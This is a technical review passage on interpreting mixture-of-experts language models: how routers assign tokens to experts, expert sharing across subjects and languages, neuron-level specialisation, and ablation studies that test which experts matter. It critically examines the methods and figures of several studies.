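Park and colleagues' Monet (2025) relies on a very large number of small experts. Lasy and colleagues credit it with showing that routing becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows. In Yang and colleagues' chess test, however, two versions of Monet did worse than the dense model, with coverage of 0.31 and 0.28 and reconstruction of 0.53 and 0.48. Their prediction loss was about the same as the other models', so in this setting the design lost little accuracy but brought no benefit. Yang and colleagues suspect that the cause is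 the shortcut Monet uses to score so many experts, because it ties the experts' scores together. This result comes from a competing team's test on a small chess model and concerns what individual units detect, so it doesn't contradict the claim that Monet's routing of ordinary text is easier to interpret.

In the most extreme version of the approach, each expert writes a single number. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, built layers with 768 tiny experts, one for each of the 768 numbers in the hidden state. Each expert reads the whole hidden state but can change only its own number. The router picks 38 experts per token, so the layer's experts write nothing to the other numbers.

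A language model described each position using passages where the position's value was especially large, then checked the description against new passages. Mankash and colleagues also tested how well descriptions of other positions fitted the same passages, and corrected the score accordingly. This correction is sensible because a vague description such as "technical text" would fit almost any position. The new model scored 0.52, compared with 0.49 for a sparse autoencoder trained on a dense model, 0.38 for the dense model itself and 0.27 for an ordinary mixture of experts.

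The ordinary mixture of experts probably did worst because all its experts write to the same positions, so each position mixes the work of many experts. This result doesn't show whether its individual experts have clear roles. It also predicted text much better than the other two models, with a loss equivalent to a perplexity of about 9.2, against 11.2 for the new design and 11.6 for the dense model. Part of this gap may be due to its size, since it has 364 million parameters and the new model has 274 million. Even so, a developer who wanted the more readable model would currently have to accept a perplexity about 20 per cent higher.

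## Observed routing in released models, and what happens inside the experts

Most released mixture-of-experts models were not trained to give their experts readable roles, so they show how much an analyst can learn from routing that nobody has tried to make interpretable.

Early reports disagreed. In 2024, "Mixtral of Experts" found no obvious pattern by topic in the routing of a model with 8 large experts per layer. "OpenMoE" found that the router in a model with 32 experts per layer sorted by token identity, so a word tended to go to the same experts whatever text surrounded it. "OLMoE" found that, in a model with 64 smaller experts per layer, the router chose some experts more often for text from certain domains.

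Xi Wang and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts differ so little because they probably began training as copies of one dense network, and they attribute the OpenMoE result to too little training. They tested neither explanation, but they checked the claim about context in gpt-oss-20b. In the first layer, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in everyday text as in text about programming. In later layers, the two sets of experts overlapped less. A six-token sentence showed the same trend when placed in an everyday context and then a medical one. We would expect this, because hidden states pick up context as they move through the layers. Whether a router seems to follow words or topics can therefore depend on the layer examined.

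### Do all subjects share the same experts?

Yan Wang and colleagues argue that specialisation by subject is largely an illusion. For their CommitteeAudit framework, they sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine groups, such as mathematics, social science, and business and law. They ran the questions through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B and averaged the router's weights for each group in each layer. They then listed each group's most-used experts, including as many as the model uses per token. The mean Jaccard overlap between lists was about 0.87 in all three models.

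An average overlap of 0.87 is very high. OLMoE's lists have eight experts each, so two lists that share $m$ experts have an overlap of $m/(16-m)$, which is 0.78 for seven shared experts and 1 for eight. The lists for two subjects therefore typically differ by one expert or none, whereas random lists would overlap by about 0.07.

Yan Wang and colleagues then looked for a "standing committee" in each layer, a small group of experts that rank consistently high for nearly all subjects. They found one to five such experts per layer and say these capture the majority of the routing weight. But in their own layer-by-layer results, the committee holds more than half of the weight in only 15 of the 90 layers across the three models, and in none of OLMoE's. Where OLMoE's committee is a single expert, that expert holds between 15 and 22 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for each of eight equally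 weighted experts.

The overlap of 0.87 was also measured only at the last token of each prompt, which is often fixed formatting. There the model is about to produce an answer letter, whatever the subject, so comparing medicine with law means comparing nearly identical cases.

They do not report the overlap over all tokens, but another of their results suggests that using only the last token inflates the overlap they do report. Across all nine subject groups, OLMoE typically used only 8 to 13 of the 64 experts in a layer (12 to 20 per cent), and a single token already uses 8. OLMoE was trained with a load-balancing loss, so it should use far more of its experts on ordinary text. The most likely explanation is that the final tokens of all these prompts gave the router almost the same input.

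The framework's rules also allow routing to differ between subjects. A group of subjects reaches the committee stage only if its routing vectors form a sufficiently distinct cluster. A router can meet this condition and still produce a committee if it always ranks the same experts highest but varies the weights or the lower-ranked experts by subject.

Yan Wang and colleagues checked whether committees also appear in web text. They took 1,000 passages in ten languages, grouped them into European, Asian, Middle Eastern and other languages, and ran them through DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the 14 layers they report, they again found committees of one to four experts, holding 12 to 66 per cent of the routing weight. This shows that small groups of busy experts are not limited to multiple-choice questions. However, they grouped the passages by language rather than subject, and they report no overlap figure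 to compare with 0.87.

Of the 28 committee places in the web-text results, only 8 belong to experts that are also on the MMLU committee for the same layer. Chance would produce about one match, so a few experts do seem to be used heavily on very different inputs. But most of the committee changes with the inputs, so it is not a fixed core used for all of them.

The evidence for what the committees do is weaker. Yan Wang and colleagues say that committee experts handle reasoning and grammar, while other experts hold knowledge of particular domains. Their evidence is a chart that marks a word-expert pair if the word repeatedly activates the expert in at least three subject groups. Words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" can easily meet this condition, but a chemical symbol that appears in only one or two groups cannot, however consistently it activates an expert.

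Masking the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite did show that the model depends on these experts. Masking one middle layer's committee, which appears to be a single expert, cut the share of correct MMLU answers from 39 to 9 per cent. In a late layer, masking cut it to 3 per cent. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3 per cent to between 36 and 38 per cent. Even when the model did answer, it was right less often than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the masking probably disrupted the form of its answers as well as its knowledge. Yan Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically mask random or equally busy experts for comparison, so we can't tell whether committee experts are special.

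When every token is counted, routing does differ between broad domains, even if it looks alike across exam subjects at the end of a prompt. Xi Wang and colleagues compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical texts in five models. Pairs of texts from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, and less similar texts used less similar experts.

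### Languages have experts of their own

Language gives the clearest routing pattern in released models, partly because researchers can hold the content fixed by comparing translations. Using this method, Bandarkar and colleagues found that languages share more experts in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. They averaged routing over every token, so fixed endings don't explain the result.

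In the middle layers, the better a model understands a language, the more closely its routing for that language tends to match its routing for English. The correlation between a language's routing divergence from English and the model's reading comprehension in that language was between −0.80 and −0.95 across these layers in OLMoE and between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b, with Qwen3-30B-A3B and Phi-3.5-MoE in between. For Bambara, which all the models understand very poorly, routing remained far from English throughout.

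To find specialised experts, Bandarkar and colleagues compared how often each expert ran on a given kind of text and on a general English sample. When they required a difference of at least 30 percentage points, no expert in any of the four models qualified both for a non-English language and for mathematics or medicine. They call this a clear separation of language from task. But few experts meet such a strict threshold, so two unrelated sets of experts might not overlap much either.

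They then tested whether these experts affect performance by raising the router scores of middle-layer experts used heavily for English mathematics questions. Average accuracy on mathematics questions in ten other languages rose from 76.4 to 78.0 per cent in Qwen3, from 57.5 to 58.9 in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9 to 71.5 in gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3, they changed the scores of only 22 experts. Gains on medical questions were one point or less, and applying the method to layers slightly outside the middle range lowered accuracy. The experts therefore contribute to mathematics performance, but Bandarkar and colleagues had to choose the threshold and strength for each model and task, which may make the gains look a little more reliable than they are.

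Yuxin Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, removed experts instead of boosting them. For each language, they identified "exclusive" experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. These are experts whose use comes mainly from that language when all the languages count equally. They then blocked the router from choosing them in the early, middle or late layers. The table gives accuracy on mathematics questions in each language when its own exclusive experts are blocked:

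| Layers blocked | Bengali | Swahili | German | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 54.8 | 88.8 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Early | 53.6 | 6.8 | 85.6 | 84.4 | 92.0 |
| Middle | 84.0 | 48.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Late | 72.4 | 20.4 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 94.4 |

Blocking the early Bengali experts cost Bengali 31 points and the other seven languages in the test an average of 2.7. For Swahili, the losses were 48 points and 1.6. This is unusually good evidence of a role, because it shows both that a language needs certain experts and that other languages mostly don't. (The small effect on other languages is partly built in, since they seldom use these experts in the first place.)

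English and Chinese dominate the training data and have the most exclusive experts. Yet blocking the English experts in early layers lowered English performance by less than a point, evidently because other experts can take over. An analyst who looked only at routing would have expected English performance to fall the most.

### When routing stops following the content

Xi Wang and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that an analyst could understand routing by studying more text, although results for whole languages or domains suggest that this could work.

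They first examined solutions to 30 problems from a mathematics competition, written by about 60 language models. They fed the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models and recorded which experts ran. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that together handled 80 per cent of the work in a layer. Solutions to the same problem by different writers shared only about 60 per cent of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same writer. Two attempts at the same problem by the same writer shared considerably more. The way a solution is written therefore affects routing about as much as the problem it solves.

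The comparison matters more than the figure of 60 per cent. If a text used all the experts in a layer equally, its set would contain 80 per cent of them, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of 0.67. An overlap of 0.6 between sets this large would therefore not indicate shared routing. All the texts are competition mathematics, so the result doesn't rule out experts for mathematics in general, but it makes it hard to believe that an expert handles, say, geometry problems regardless of how they are written.

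They also gave Ling-mini, a model tuned to follow instructions, pairs of related requests, such as to explain one concept in plain or in mathematical language, or to solve the same problem in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. Once it began to write, some pairs stayed similar and others diverged sharply, and the routing on the prompt did not predict which pairs would diverge.

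Unsurprisingly, prompts with much the same wording used the same experts, but the answers to them did not. Most MMLU questions are under 100 tokens long, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in reply, so a study that records routing only on the questions misses most of what the experts do.

Xi Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b two unrelated texts, a very difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. While reading them, the model used almost exactly the same experts for both in its later layers. The researchers then kept only the 12 busiest of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen using a single paragraph they had written. The model's prediction loss rose by less than 10 per cent on prompts about four different topics, but it rose substantially when the texts also included answers.

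Those 20 experts would have seemed useless if judged only by their work on prompts. Xi Wang and colleagues suspect that the late layers are already preparing the reply. Gpt-oss-20b starts its reasoning in much the same way whatever the user asks, so hidden states from very different prompts become similar, and a linear router must route them similarly. Two findings support this explanation. Removing the chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation, weakened the effect. ERNIE-4.5, a comparable model that does not write out its reasoning first, showed no such collapse.

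This is mainly a finding about gpt-oss-20b with its chat template, not a general rule about late layers. Other models showed something similar only when Xi Wang and colleagues repeated the input text up to 12 times. But if late layers can represent what comes next rather than what the text is about, there is another reason to distrust an overlap measured at the last token of an exam question.

### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

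The analyses so far have looked at whole experts. Each expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and Zhou and colleagues asked whether domains are easier to see in individual neurons. They studied six models: OLMoE, GLM-4.7-Flash and four from the Qwen family. They used nine groups of text, with free text and multiple-choice questions for each of general chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, and only free text for code.

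They scored each neuron by the size of what it adds to the layer's output:

$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\,a(t)\big)^2}$$

Here $a(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $p(t)$ is the router's weight for its expert (zero if the router did not select it), and $w$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the output per unit of activation. Suppose $w$ has length 2 and two tokens reach the expert, one with a router weight of 0.4 and an activation of 0.5, the other with a router weight of 0.1 and an activation of 2. Weight times activation is 0.2 for both tokens, so the score is $2\sqrt{0.04+0.04}$, or 0.57. A token that the router does not send to this expert adds nothing to the score, even if the neuron would have responded strongly to it.

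For each group of texts, Zhou and colleagues took the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in every layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 per cent, and random sets would share 6.25 per cent. The models therefore use recognisably different neurons for different kinds of text.

"Kinds of text" is more accurate than "domains" because format matters a great deal. Zhou and colleagues also compared free text with multiple-choice questions on the same subject. Averaged over four selection sizes, overlap was about 64 per cent when subject and format both matched, about 35 per cent when only the subject matched, and about 17 per cent across all pairs of different groups. The drop from changing the format was therefore larger than the further drop from also changing the subject. Subject still has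 its own effect, since large gaps remain when all the texts have the same format.

Differences in vocabulary could also produce these results, as the OpenMoE finding would suggest, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement using only tokens that occur in every group. Just 6 to 11 distinct tokens qualified, depending on the model, and they made up 9 to 16 per cent of the text. Overlap between groups rose (from 24 to 48 per cent in OLMoE), so common words account for some of the sharing. But the gap between same-group and different-group overlap was still 74 to 91 per cent of its original size, so the same common token relies on partly different neurons in a medical text and in a program.

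These neurons are concentrated in some experts, but the groups are not neatly separated by expert. The tenth of experts with the most selected neurons held 42 to 74 per cent of a group's total. Zhou and colleagues then looked at neurons selected for only one group and called an expert enriched for that group if it held a significantly larger share of them than expected. For example, if medicine accounts for 10 per cent of such neurons in a layer but 30 per cent in one expert, that expert is enriched threefold.

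An expert enriched for one domain, such as medicine, can still get much of its traffic from others. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts enriched for a typical group make up 16 per cent of the layer. They receive 40 per cent of that group's traffic and 14 per cent of the traffic from other groups, which is close to the 16 per cent they would get if traffic were spread evenly. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the two shares are much closer together, at 27 and 23 per cent.

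Zhou and colleagues ranked experts by their enrichment in a group's neurons and by how much the router favours them for that group on new text. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was between 0.37 and 0.67, depending on the model. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a neuron's score rises each time the router sends its expert another token. Adjusting the scores for the number of tokens reduced the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.38. Routing preference is therefore a real but fairly weak clue to which experts hold a domain's neurons.

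Routing also can't explain why domains use different parts of the experts they share. If routing were the only cause, two domains that shared an expert would rank its neurons in the same order. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this would give an overlap of about 29 per cent between domains, but the actual overlap is 16 per cent.

This could reconcile the early reports. A domain can have its own neurons, and its text can be routed slightly more often to certain experts, while most experts still handle a mix of domains. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this explains why Mixtral showed no clear division by topic, which is plausible, but Mixtral is not one of their six models.

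To test whether the models depend on these neurons, Zhou and colleagues deleted the top 10 per cent for one group at a time. Without the code neurons, all six models scored between 0 and 0.4 per cent on two programming tests. With either set of mathematics neurons deleted, none scored above 1.1 per cent on GSM8K, although three had scored above 90 per cent before. Deleting a random 10 per cent never lowered a test score by more than 16 points, so the damage clearly depends on which neurons are missing rather than how many.

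The deleted neurons may do more than code or mathematics. The top 10 per cent for code includes neurons also used for other groups, and Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks from the matching group. A model that could no longer write a coherent sentence would also score zero on programming. They could settle this by deleting the code neurons and testing the model on medicine, or by deleting only neurons selected for a single group.

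Deleting the medical multiple-choice neurons from Qwen1.5-MoE raised its score on a medical test from 14.6 to 46.4 per cent. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, while the modified model mostly answered "yes" or "no", which are correct more often. Zhou and colleagues rightly treat the higher score as a change in how the model tends to answer, not an improvement in its medical knowledge.

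### Why frequent use is poor evidence

An expert's effect on a layer depends on how often the router selects it, how much weight it gets and how large its output is. Suppose one expert runs on half of all medical tokens, with a weight of 0.1 and outputs of length 1. Its average contribution across all medical tokens has size 0.05. A second expert runs on only 2 per cent of them, with a weight of 0.5 and outputs of length 10. When it runs, it contributes 50 times as much as the first expert does, so its average contribution is 0.1, twice as large, although a count of selections would rank it lower.

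An expert can make a large contribution that may not matter, because another expert would have supplied much the same thing, as seems to happen with English in Qwen3-30B-A3B. An expert's importance depends on how much worse the model does without it, and the only way to measure that is to interfere with the expert.

In *What Gets Activated*, Guimin Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish "domain experts", which the router often selects for a domain, from "driver experts", which strongly affect the output. The models were Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, and the domains were emotions in television dialogue, MMLU and school mathematics from GSM8K.

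An expert's domain score is $(1-H)\,A$, where $A$ is the share of a domain's tokens that go to the expert and $H$ is the average of $-p\log p$ over its router weights $p$. The factor $1-H$ is supposed to be high when the router chooses the expert confidently, but it is also high when the weights are negligible. With natural logarithms, the factor is 0.91 for a weight of 0.9, 0.63 for 0.37 and 0.92 for 0.02. The formula also doesn't compare one domain with another, so an expert that receives a large share of the tokens in every domain can score highly in all of them.

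To find driver experts, Guimin Hu and colleagues slightly changed the router scores and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. They then weakened each kind of expert by multiplying its router scores by a factor below one, such as 0.8. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Task and change | Mixtral | DeepSeek-MoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, unchanged | 80.1 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
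| Domain experts weakened | 78.1 | 81.3 | 80.4 |
| Driver experts weakened | 75.2 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| MMLU, unchanged | 63.2 | 47.6 | 60.1 |
| Domain experts weakened | 63.0 | 45.5 | 59.0 |
| Driver experts weakened | 62.5 | 47.0 | 59.1 |
| Emotions, unchanged | 51.4 | 60.8 | 61.3 |
| Domain experts weakened | 44.1 | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| Driver experts weakened | 43.1 | 51.5 | 50.3 |

Weakening the driver experts did more harm than weakening the domain experts on mathematics and emotions in all three models. On MMLU, weakening the domain experts did slightly more harm in two of the three models. Taken at face value, these results support the idea that the experts a domain uses most are often not the ones its answers depend on most.

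Three problems make these numbers harder to interpret. Guimin Hu and colleagues report no test with randomly chosen experts, so weakening any experts might have a similar effect. Multiplying a score by 0.8 weakens an expert only if the score is positive, because a score of −1 rises to −0.8. When they strengthened the experts instead, the mathematics results for domain and driver experts matched to four decimal places in each of the three models. Either the two sets contained the same experts in that test, or one row is a copying error.

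The mathematics scores are also surprisingly high. Zhou and colleagues measured 19.9 per cent on GSM8K for the chat version of Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with 81.2 per cent for the version here. The two teams probably scored the answers very differently. The distinction between frequently used experts and influential ones is sound, but it needs a cleaner test.

Showing that an expert is important doesn't show what it does. When removing a committee expert stops DeepSeek-V2-Lite from giving usable answers, that expert could have been handling reasoning, grammar or the format of a reply. EMO's expert-removal test had a similar limit. To identify an expert's function, researchers would need to remove it, compare the damage with that from removing another expert used equally often, and check which other abilities survive. The language experiment by Yuxin Chen and colleagues comes closest, but it describes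 an expert's function only as specifically as "needed for Swahili".

A description that predicts routing, like those RouterInterp produces, doesn't fill this gap either, because the computation inside an expert can change while its inputs stay the same. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared successive checkpoints of OLMoE, which are copies of the model saved during training. Experts kept almost the same order of importance from one checkpoint to the next, with a median rank correlation of 0.99. The median for individual neurons was 0.94, and their correlation between the first and last checkpoints of pre-training averaged only 0.34.

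They also picked out 240 cases, each covering one domain in one layer between two successive checkpoints, in which the routing barely changed (no more than 5 per cent of the traffic moved between experts) but the neurons' rank correlation was below 0.90. The pattern held on new text in 209 of them. In each of those 209, most of the change in neuron importance took place within experts, where a count of routed tokens would not have detected it.
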